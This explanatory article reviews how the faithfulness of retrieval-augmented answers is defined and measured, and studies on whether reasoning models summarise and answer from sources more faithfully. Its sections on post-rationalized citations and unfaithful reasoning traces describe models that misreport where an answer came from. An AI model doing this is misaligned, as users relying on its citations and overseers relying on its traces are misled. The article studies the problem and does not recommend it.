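# Faithfulness of retrieval-augmented generation and the role of reasoning models

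## What does it mean for an answer based on retrieved text to be faithful?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component looks through an outside collection of text for passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do assistants that answer from a company's own files. Many of these models are now reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer.

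Researchers often call a good answer from a retrieval-augmented system "faithful", but they use the word for several different things. It can mean that the answer agrees with the retrieved passages, that a citation points to the passage the answer actually came from, or that the model's intermediate text accurately describes how it reached the answer. An answer can easily have one of these properties without the others, and a test for one usually gives no evidence about the rest.

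### From documents to a cited answer

The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). A language model stores a good deal of factual knowledge in its weights during training and can recall it without being given a passage. This knowledge, called parametric memory, is hard to update, and nobody can inspect it to find where a statement came from. Lewis and colleagues therefore added a searchable index of Wikipedia, which people can read, correct and replace.

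Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question, when the operator cleans the documents and cuts them into passages, or chunks, because whole documents are too long to search and use well. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Tang, Li and colleagues note in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), that cutting at a fixed length is fast but can split an idea between two chunks. One remedy, included in the seven-stage pipeline described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to let neighbouring chunks overlap a little and to keep headings and dates attached to them.

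The system then indexes the chunks. A sparse index matches exact words, which suits names, code and identification numbers. A dense index turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together even when they share no words. Lewis and colleagues used a dense index, in which the probability of retrieving passage z for question x follows

p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x)),

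where d(z) is the vector for the passage and q(x) the vector for the question. The better the two line up, the likelier the passage is to come back. Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the rankings.

The system may first rewrite the question as a better search query. It retrieves some candidate texts, and a slower, more exact model reranks them. The best few go into the prompt beside the question, and the language model writes an answer, often with a citation after each statement. For example, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) retrieved 30 chunks per question by word matching, reranked them, and gave the top five to Command R+, a model Cohere trained for this kind of work. Command R+ predicted which documents were relevant and which ones it should cite, and wrote an answer without citations. It then wrote the answer again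 with citations, so it was attaching them to statements it had already written.

Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for passages to support it. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design. In agentic search, by contrast, the model chooses what to look up over several turns.

Retrieval does not force a model to use the text it receives. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. When none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that could only copy from documents would have scored zero. They counted this as an advantage, and it does improve accuracy. But while some of those answers may have rested on indirect clues in the passages, others presumably came from the model's memory, and the score does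 not separate the two.

A single phrase can even draw on both the retrieved text and what the model learned in training. When the system of Lewis and colleagues wrote the book title "The Sun Also Rises", it relied on one retrieved document for the start of the title, then relied on it less for the rest. The same generator could finish the title without retrieval when given only "The Sun".

### Reasoning models and how developers train them

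The intermediate text that a reasoning model writes is its reasoning trace, also known as its chain of thought. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, put the arrangement in one line:

T, A = M(x, C).

The model M takes a prompt x and a context C, and returns a trace T and an answer A. In RAG, the context contains the retrieved passages.

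Traces began as a prompting trick. Users found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made an ordinary model write out its working and do better on hard problems. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do this without the prompt. They differ from earlier chat models in their training, but not obviously in their architecture. Some models also have a thinking mode that can be switched on or off to control whether they produce a trace, without changing the weights. Comparing the two settings helps researchers separate the effect of the trace from the other differences that exist between separate models.

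Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and a reward signal makes successful ones more likely. The reward can score individual steps (a process reward) or only whether the final answer is correct (an outcome reward). DeepSeek-R1 popularized a simple outcome reward, in which a short deterministic program checks the answer and typically returns yes or no.

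For a question about retrieved text, an outcome reward is the same whether the model read the answer in a passage or recalled it from training, and whether or not the trace describes what happened. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of search agents, arguing that developers optimize the final answer and overlook the steps that lead to it. Those steps may still be right, but this part of the training gives no direct reason to expect them to be.

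### Four properties that share a name

Truth is the simplest of the four. A statement is true if it matches the world, whatever the passages contain.

An answer is grounded if the passages that the model received support it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test whether a source P supports a statement s by asking whether an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately leave out truth, so a statement that repeats an error in the source still passes, and someone has to judge the quality of the source separately. Many papers call groundedness "faithfulness", including *Ragas* (2023), which introduced a set of automatic scores for RAG systems.

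Citation faithfulness concerns one statement and the one document cited for it. Wallat and colleagues require that the document be among those the model retrieved, that it support the statement, and that it have had a causal effect on the statement. Most evaluations measure citation correctness, which requires only that the document support the statement. The causal condition is the difficult one, and *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes it as a critical assumption that nobody has verified.

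Process faithfulness concerns the reasoning trace, or any other explanation of a model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition, that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

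Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that perfect faithfulness was probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They wanted researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than simply classify it as faithful or unfaithful. This seems right, because a model's traces can still be useful even if a single counterexample proves that they are sometimes inaccurate.

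Wang and colleagues report that many researchers confuse agreement with the input and accuracy about the model's reasoning. This matters because a buyer who reads that a system scores 95% on faithfulness could reasonably conclude that its traces are trustworthy, but a score that measures groundedness is no evidence of that.

### The capital of Germany

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of Germany?", which any current model can answer from memory. Suppose the system retrieves two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. The first three rows below are their cases. The last row adds a case in which someone has altered document 1 to name Bonn.

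| How the answer arose | True | Grounded | Citation correct | Citation faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model took "Berlin" from document 1 and cited document 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model recalled "Berlin" and cited document 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model recalled "Berlin" and cited document 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The model took "Bonn" from the altered document 1 and cited it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

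A reader who clicks on the citation to document 2 will find the mistake. But when the model recalls "Berlin" from memory and cites document 1, its output is identical to that of a model that used document 1. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, where the model produces an answer first and then attaches a citation that appears to fit. They looked for it by planting phrases in other documents.

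Suppose the model recalled "Berlin", but its reasoning trace reads, "Document 1 gives the capital as Berlin, so the answer is Berlin." The trace describes document 1 correctly but misreports where the answer came from, so it lacks process faithfulness. If the trace had instead read, "The capital is Berlin, which I already know, and document 1 agrees," it would be accurate about the process, but the citation would still fail the causal condition. Process faithfulness and citation faithfulness are therefore different properties, even though both concern what caused the answer.

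Faithfulness hardly matters for a question like the capital of Germany, which the model can answer correctly from memory. It matters when the model's memory is out of date or mistaken, and when the documents are too long or technical for the reader to check. Wallat and colleagues mention legal and medical questions. With such questions, a user relies on the citation as a sign that the model worked from the source. If the model habitually answers from memory instead, this does no visible harm until its memory and the source disagree.

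A statement can also be true and ungrounded. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, looked at one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article described how Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It did not mention the year of the election. A model's summary placed the election in 2016, which was correct, and so did the summary that a journalist had written. Maynez and colleagues call such an addition a factual hallucination. (The model's summary also named a Conservative MP who does not exist, so as a whole it was still false.)

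They were willing to accept true additions of this kind, since a good summary often draws on background knowledge. But in their data, over 90% of the material that the 2020 summarizers added from outside the article was wrong. Current models recall far more, so the proportion is presumably lower now. Whether a true addition is a fault depends on the task. It may be welcome when someone wants the background to a news story, but if they ask what a particular contract provides, a correct remark about how such contracts normally work is the wrong answer.

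### How researchers score groundedness

An answer of several sentences can be partly supported, so the usual method splits it into separate claims and calculates the fraction that the passages support. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the side effects of aspirin and a passage that lists stomach irritation, bleeding, kidney problems at high doses and, rarely, allergic reactions. An answer that names irritation, bleeding, allergic reactions and hair loss would score 0.75, because the passage supports three of its four claims.

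Splitting an answer into claims is hard because a sentence often loses its meaning out of context. In the main example of Rashkin and colleagues, a system replies "he was 25 years old" to a question about the musician George Harrison. No one can check that sentence alone. Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" is too vague, since it was true for only one year. The checkable claim is that Harrison was 25 when the album "Wonderwall Music" came out.

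Readers sometimes have to work out whether a passage supports a claim. The passage in that example gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, and the reader has to subtract one from the other. Another of their examples gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the claim follows only if the reader knows that these three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three figures are for the cinema versions.

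One tool researchers use to check claims in bulk is an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether a claim (the hypothesis) follows from a passage (the premise). Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores tracked human judgements of groundedness better than older scores, which compare a summary with a reference summary by counting shared words or measuring similarity. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) recounts that ALCE, a widely used test of cited answers, also bases its citation scoring on entailment models.

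An LLM judge is a general language model that is given the passage, the claim or the whole answer, and written grading instructions. *Ragas* uses this method, as does FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 1,719 examples in which models write long answers from documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that three models from different companies served as judges. They first checked whether an answer was eligible, meaning that it addressed the user's request at all, and then whether the document supported it. Without the eligibility check, a model could score well by writing almost nothing. The second version, in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the same prompts and updates the judges.

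The choice of checker affects the result. Zhou and colleagues used both an entailment model and an LLM judge on a related task, which was to decide whether a search agent's query followed from the reasoning just before it. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions (ones that need facts from more than one passage), the judge accepted 81.7% of one agent's queries and the entailment model accepted 76.7%. The two agreed on 83.1% of cases. Zhou and colleagues added the judge because strict entailment can reject a sensible query that the reasoning only implies. So small differences between groundedness scores from different papers probably mean very little.

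### Why the cause of an answer needs an experiment

Even perfect checkers could not distinguish the model that read "Berlin" in document 1 from the model that recalled it. The passage and the claim are the same in both cases, so any method that looks only at those two texts must return the same verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People can judge whether it is plausible. Asking the model where its answer came from doesn't establish faithfulness either, since the reply may itself be inaccurate.

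In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether entailment scores could distinguish between answers drawn from memory and answers drawn from the passages, using answers whose origin they had established by other means. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the scores for six models ran from 0.45 to 0.55. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the problem, since a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their set-up complicates that explanation, because they had edited the passages. An answer from memory therefore contradicted its cited passage, and a good entailment model should have detected the contradiction. The argument from identical inputs still holds, but this result also reveals a weakness in the checkers.

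One can test whether part of the input caused the output by changing that part, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. The simplest such intervention is deletion. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures each passage's influence by removing the passage and running the question again. It scores influence separately from the correctness of the answer and the match between the cited and expected sources, which are also scored separately from each other.

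Deletion, however, can't always show whether the model used a document. If document 1 is removed, the model will very likely still answer "Berlin". It may never have used the document, or it may have used it and fallen back on memory once the document was gone. Substitution is more informative because it makes the passages disagree with the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues find a value that occurs in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask again. If the model gives the false value, it relied on the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory. They discard cases where it gives both values or neither. The replacement has to cover every occurrence, including those in titles. An early version of the test left the titles unchanged, so a model could read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" above a text that now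 gave another year, and the test wrongly counted its answer as recall.

Substitution has a flaw too, because it creates a conflict that the original question didn't have. A model might well rely on a passage that looks normal but reject one that looks absurd. Abbas and colleagues found some sign of this when they changed dates. The further they moved a date from its true value, the more often the models stuck to the original. The rate measured by such a test therefore depends on the size of the edits.

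Researchers also differ somewhat on what causal role the retrieved text must play. Tang and colleagues hold that a correct answer counts as a gain from retrieval only if the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. By that standard "Berlin" never counts, because the model could already answer correctly without the evidence. Wallat and colleagues require only that the document had a causal effect on the statement, so an answer can qualify even if the model could have recalled it but took it from the document instead. Their condition suits citations better, since a person who looks up a fact they already half remember can still cite the book honestly. It is also harder to test, because the model could have produced the same answer from memory.

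The same method works on reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers cut a trace short or insert a mistake into it, then let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same no matter how much of the trace they remove or corrupt, it probably did not depend on the trace.

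## Do reasoning models keep closer to a source when they summarise it?

Summarisation is the simplest test of groundedness because the model is given the whole source. Retrieval cannot miss the right passage, and the task needs little inference. Reasoning helps with questions that involve combining several facts, but a summary rarely requires this. If writing a reasoning trace generally made models keep closer to a text, it should also make their summaries more faithful.

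Reasoning models mostly don't keep closer to a source when they summarise it. They pick out more of what matters, but the source supports about the same share of their statements as it does without reasoning, or a slightly smaller share. The differences in support are so small that using a different checker can reverse them.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 scored worse than DeepSeek-V3

Much of the early evidence comes from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented systems and software for detecting unsupported content. Since 2023 it has run a public leaderboard on which language models summarise news and encyclopedia articles. The original version used about 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than about 217 words. A small classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), compares each summary with its article and scores it from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). Vectara calls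 any unsupported content a hallucination, even if it is true.

In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported that 14.3% of R1's summaries contained unsupported content, compared with 3.9% for V3, its predecessor without reasoning. The median scores were close, at 0.91 and 0.93, but R1's scores were much more spread out. Vectara suspected that many of R1's failures were borderline cases.

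Vectara also graded the summaries with pairs of LLM judges, following the method of FACTS Grounding. R1 still did worse, but by a factor of about 1.5, compared with nearly 4 under HHEM. For OpenAI's models, the ranking depended on the checker. HHEM gave the reasoning model o1 a higher hallucination rate than GPT-4o (2.4% against 1.5%), but every pair of judges ranked o1 as the better of the two. Vectara reasonably concluded that it was too early to blame reasoning.

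Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes an experiment to find the cause. The company put R1's reasoning traces into V3's prompt and had V3 write the summaries. If the traces were the source of the unsupported content, V3's hallucination rate should have risen. Instead it fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara only told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. V3 may have filtered out bad material in R1's traces, so the test isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the problem came from how DeepSeek trained R1 rather than from reasoning itself.

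Vectara's explanation is that R1 "overhelps" by adding background that the article leaves out. When summarising an article about *Weekly Idol*, R1 correctly called the programme a South Korean television show, but the article did not mention the country. In another summary, R1 called the film *Rio* "animated", which is also true but not in the source.

To check this, Vectara took 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's, and had five people annotate both summaries. They classed an unsupported addition as benign if a reader would accept it because it was true or obvious.

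| Model | Summaries with unsupported content | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

On these articles, R1 added far more true background than V3 but made almost the same number of errors that a reader would object to. The sample can't give overall error rates, because Vectara chose articles on which HHEM's verdicts were split, but it does make the headline figure look much less alarming.

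Vectara also used these summaries to argue that HHEM is better than an LLM judge. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries, while a judge with a simple prompt agreed on 14%. But the annotators had found unsupported content in 46 of the 50, so a checker that flagged every summary would have scored 92%. HHEM scored 70% on V3's summaries, where a checker that passed every summary would have scored 62%. The simple judge's low score is more informative, because it means the judge missed most of R1's unsupported additions. That probably explains much of the gap between HHEM's and the judges' figures for R1.

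### The harder leaderboard of late 2025

By 2025 the best models had bunched together at the top of the original leaderboard. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, for example, reported rates of 1.4% and 1.49%. On 1,000 articles that is a difference of about one summary. (The reasoning model o3-mini, at its high setting, did better than both with 0.795%.)

Vectara therefore built a new test in late 2025, with about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are difficult texts, such as a page from a chip manual on how the device starts up. Vectara's prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to keep the summary within a fifth of the passage's length. It includes the lines "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A summary counts as hallucinated if HHEM scores it below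 0.5. Refusals do not count, but Vectara publishes how often each model answers, so readers can see whether a model may have a lower rate because it declined the hard articles.

Reasoning models did badly. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. These models are now about a year old or more, so these figures from late 2025 are of little use for choosing a model today.

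The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in size, training and age, any of which could explain it. Flash-Lite can also produce a reasoning trace, so this isn't a clean comparison between a model that reasons and one that doesn't.

Vectara's prompt also forbids inference. A summary that adds up the running times of three films would break this rule, though it could still count as grounded under the test of Rashkin and colleagues. A model trained to draw conclusions will presumably break the rule more often than one that tends to copy, even when its conclusions are right.

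Summary length also affects Vectara's results, because Vectara gives one verdict per summary and a longer summary has more chances to fail. Suppose that the source supports 96% of a model's claims and that the errors fall at random. A summary of ten claims then has about a 34% chance of containing an unsupported claim, and a summary of twenty has about a 56% chance, even though the error rate per claim is the same. Vectara's length limit reduces this problem but does not remove it, and the company publishes each model's average summary length beside its rate.

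Vectara also benefits commercially when well-known models fail often. It sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. None of this makes the figures wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them because the articles are private and the commercial version of HHEM grades the summaries.

### Comparing a model with and without reasoning

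Better evidence comes from studies that compare versions of the same model. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models 1,800 conversations of 128 to 32,000 tokens, including customer-service chats, medical consultations, meetings and film scripts. The only instruction was "Summarize the above conversation."

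They scored each summary on completeness, conciseness and groundedness. Completeness is the share of a conversation's key facts that the summary includes. Gemini 3 Pro extracted these key facts, 27,631 in total, and people settled the doubtful cases. Conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact. Groundedness is the share of a summary's facts that the conversation supports. To measure it, DeepSeek-V3.2 split each summary into single facts and checked each one against the conversation. Because groundedness is a share, a long summary doesn't lose marks merely for being long.

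The study includes four models in both a thinking and a non-thinking version. The two versions of a model may differ somewhat in their final training, but they are much more alike than any two models from different companies. The table gives the scores in per cent, first without thinking and then with it.

| Model | Completeness | Conciseness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8 → 68.9 | 76.9 → 83.6 | 95.3 → 93.9 |
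| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 → 60.0 | 77.6 → 81.6 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9 → 56.8 | 76.6 → 81.3 | 92.9 → 92.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3 → 61.7 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 95.5 → 95.5 |

Thinking improved completeness and conciseness every time, by four to nine points, but never improved groundedness. A plausible reason is that choosing what matters in a long conversation requires comparing its parts, and a reasoning trace gives the model room to do that. Restating a chosen fact correctly takes much less thought.

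Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning increases the risk of hallucination seems slightly too strong. Reasoning did raise Qwen3-235B's share of unsupported facts from 4.7% to 6.1%, but the two smaller Qwen models got worse by less than half a point, and GLM-4.6 did not get worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 (96.4%) and GPT-4o (96.3%) were statistically indistinguishable.

DeepSeek's R1 scores 95.7% here and V3 scores 96.2%. R1 is still worse, but it falls short on 4.3% of facts compared with 3.8% for V3, whereas Vectara found nearly four times as many bad summaries from R1 as from V3. The two results don't contradict each other, because the texts and prompts differ. Still, the original headline misled anyone who took it to mean that R1 was several times less reliable.

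For Qwen3-235B, how much groundedness fell with thinking also depended on the kind of conversation. In meetings, which averaged about 10,000 tokens, thinking raised completeness from 41.9% to 55.0% and lowered groundedness by only 0.4 points. Film and television scripts showed much the same pattern. Groundedness fell more, by 2.4 points, in short customer-service chats, where the model had less room to improve. Qwen3-14B did not follow this pattern and lost the most groundedness in meetings.

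These comparisons rest on an automatic checker that makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested it on facts that people had labelled, and its balanced accuracy was 87.1%. This is the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported facts, so guessing would score 50%. Random mistakes largely cancel out over more than a million facts, but a systematic bias would remain. If the checker tends to reject facts that take a small inference to confirm, and thinking models state more of these, part of the apparent loss comes from the checker. Rankings of the models by two other LLM judges correlated strongly with the original ones, which is reassuring, though all three judges could share that bias.

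### More reasoning, mixed results

As part of *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested the effect of varying how much a model reasons. They used 100 documents from each of eight datasets and measured groundedness with two automatic scores. SummaC uses an entailment model to compare the sentences of the summary with those of the source, and AlignScore uses a model trained to judge whether the information in two texts matches.

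The main comparison covers GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 with eight prompts that make it reason, and three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5. Some of the reasoning prompts, for example, asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step, or to draft a summary and revise it. Drafting and revising made the summaries more like human-written ones, at least when the prompt contained no examples. But groundedness stayed fairly low with most of the reasoning prompts, while GPT-5 had the highest groundedness scores on average. Human raters also scored GPT-5 highest of the five systems they compared, at 4.42 out of 5.

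GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1 seems to favour reasoning models, contrary to Vectara's leaderboard, but it could come from any difference in how the two models were trained. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high, AlignScore fell on all three datasets. SummaC fell less, and similarity to the human summaries stayed flat. They describe this as over-thinking.

One of their examples shows how a summary can go wrong without adding any outside fact. A how-to article explains that vegetable sticks for cooking should be two to three inches long, and that raw ones can be longer. One reasoning prompt made GPT-4.1 summarise the article in chunks and then combine the results, and the final summary gave two to three inches as the length for all sticks. GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt kept the distinction between cooked and raw sticks, as did GPT-5.

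The over-thinking result is less certain than it looks. Yuan and Zhang repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens.

| Documents | AlignScore at 0 / 256 / 1,024 | SummaC at 0 / 256 / 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| News (CNN/DM) | 0.49 / 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.33 / 0.32 |
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 0.88 / 0.98 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.53 |
| Tables (SciGen) | 0.989 / 0.994 / 0.987 | 0.31 / 0.29 / 0.30 |

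A small thinking budget gave the best AlignScore on all three datasets. On the scientific papers, the largest budget gave the worst AlignScore but the best SummaC score. Both metrics scored the same summaries, so at least one of them is measuring something other than groundedness. With 100 documents and a single run per setting, chance may also play a part.

On Vectara's original leaderboard, by contrast, GPT-5's summaries were better grounded when it reasoned more. A copy from 12 August 2025 on Ecosyste.ms, a site that catalogues open-source software, lists its hallucination rate as 4.9% with minimal reasoning, compared with the 1.4% that TechRadar reported for the high setting. On about 1,000 articles, that is roughly 49 bad summaries against 14, too large a gap to attribute to chance. More reasoning therefore improved GPT-5's groundedness as measured by HHEM on short articles but reduced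 it as measured by AlignScore on a different set of texts, so the direction of the effect is still uncertain.

### Whether better checkers change the ranking

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested a range of faithfulness checkers on four sets of summaries that people had annotated. The best checker averaged under 78% balanced accuracy. Several of the team work at Vectara and so helped to document the weaknesses of their own company's detector.

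FaithBench, the hardest of the four sets, has 75 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard, each summarised by ten models. Its creators chose articles on which detectors had often disagreed, and annotators marked each unsupported passage as unwanted, benign or questionable. The best ordinary method scored 68.8%. AlignScore scored between 50% and 63%, depending on its version and on whether it checked whole summaries or single claims. This is another reason for caution about the over-thinking result. The open version of HHEM scored 52.6% on whole summaries, but the test is slightly biased against HHEM because its disagreements with other detectors helped to select the articles.

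Errors of this size matter a lot when true rates are low. If a detector wrongly flags one good summary in ten, a model that never adds anything will still appear to have a 10% hallucination rate.

Tamber and colleagues propose a method called FaithJudge. It gives an LLM judge the article, the summary to grade, and other models' summaries of the same article with human annotations. The annotations mark which statements in those summaries people found unsupported and how they classified them. In the test, the judge was given nine of the ten FaithBench summaries of an article and graded the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84%. But someone must first annotate several summaries of every article, so the method suits a fixed benchmark and not whatever documents a company's users search.

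The 84% also leaves out the benign and questionable cases. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content but only 34 of the 84 benign ones, so it would miss most additions like "South Korean". Nearly all of R1's extra errors in Vectara's sample were of this kind, so a model like R1 should do better on a leaderboard based on FaithJudge than on one based on HHEM.

FaithJudge and Vectara's existing leaderboard rank models differently. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten FaithBench models by the number of summaries in which people had found any problem. Compared with that human-based ranking, FaithJudge's had six inversions and Vectara's had 16. If an inversion means a pair of models in the wrong order, Vectara's leaderboard got more than a third of the 45 pairs wrong.

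Reasoning models also look better on FaithJudge. In a later list from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the lowest hallucination rates, at 6.26% and 6.65%. An updated release of R1 follows at 9.78%, compared with 15.85% for GPT-4o. The first release of R1 did much worse than GPT-4o on Vectara's original leaderboard.

But FaithJudge's overall rate covers question answering from passages and business descriptions written from structured data, as well as summaries. Tamber and colleagues break down an earlier list by task. In that list, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower overall rate than Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model without reasoning (7.63% against 10.18%). But it did no better on article summaries, where it had 32 failures out of 222 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 31. Its overall lead came entirely from the business descriptions, where it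 had six failures out of 150 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 20.

The choice of judge also affects the rates more than the ranking. Tamber and colleagues had three models grade their own and one another's answers, about 500 from each. Of o3-mini's answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29, o3-mini itself flagged 64, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94. All three judges still ranked Llama last and disagreed only about which of the other two came first. Rates from different leaderboards therefore can't be compared, but a clear difference in rank within one leaderboard may well be real.

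Whether a harmless addition should count as an error depends on the task, as with the election year in the Zac Goldsmith summary. One of Vectara's articles reported that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that they were cannabis plants. R1 was right, but "cannabis" would not belong in an account of what the police said. Vectara's newer prompt forbids outside knowledge, so an addition like this breaks an explicit instruction. Zhou and colleagues' prompt had no such rule, but the models they tested still lost marks for additions.

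## When does reasoning before answering improve answers drawn from several passages?

Reasoning helps much more with questions that need facts from several passages than it does with summaries. The gains are largest when a model has to find one fact before it can look up the next, or has to keep track of many facts at once. In one test, reasoning raised a model's accuracy from 13% to 98%. But a model already trained to search did slightly worse with reasoning on, and reasoning can make it harder for a model to copy a detail correctly from its input.

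### A question that needs two passages

*Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "where was the director of the film Inception born" as an example in a prompt. Suppose a system retrieves three passages for it. Passage 1 is about the film and names Christopher Nolan as the director. Passage 2 is a biography of Nolan that gives London as his birthplace but does not mention *Inception*. Passage 3 is a biography of Steven Spielberg, who comes from Cincinnati.

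Passages 2 and 3 look equally relevant to the question because each gives a film director's birthplace. Choosing between them requires the name "Nolan", which is not in the question.

A reasoning model can answer this in two steps. It first finds the director in passage 1 and writes "Christopher Nolan directed Inception". The name is now part of the text that the model reads when it produces each later word. The model then only has to look up Nolan's birthplace, which it finds in passage 2, and answer London.

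Without a reasoning trace, the model has to produce "London" as the first word of its answer. A language model computes each word, or piece of a word, by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Within those layers, it must work out that the director is Nolan and then use his name to pick passage 2 over passage 3. The name exists only as a pattern of internal activity, and the second lookup has to happen in the layers left after the first. A third lookup would have to fit into the same layers. Writing the name down removes this limit because the model can then read the name as part of the text and start the next lookup from the first layer. If the name is wrong, however, later steps would probably build on the mistake.

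Models can sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked models to immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to rule out memorised answers. The models it tested could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they sometimes succeeded when one fact was real.

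Both tests used facts that the models learned in training. Finding facts in passages is probably easier than recalling them, so these figures may overstate the difficulty for a retrieval system. But they show that each extra hop makes a direct answer less reliable.

### Counting and finding records in a long text

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model when it writes down partial results. They scattered short records through long texts, such as essays by Paul Graham. Each record gave a score for a city or, in some tests, a flower.

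Two of their tasks used ten records in a text of about 10,000 tokens. In one, the model had to name the record at a given position, such as the seventh, and its score. In the other, it had to count the records in one category, such as those about cities. They ran 300 inputs per task on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with thinking off and on.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking |
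|---|---|---|---|
| Find the record at a given position | Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 97.7% |
| Find the record at a given position | Gemma-4-E4B | 26.3% | 78.0% |
| Count the records in a category | Qwen3-8B | 32.3% | 96.0% |
| Count the records in a category | Gemma-4-E4B | 30.3% | 61.7% |

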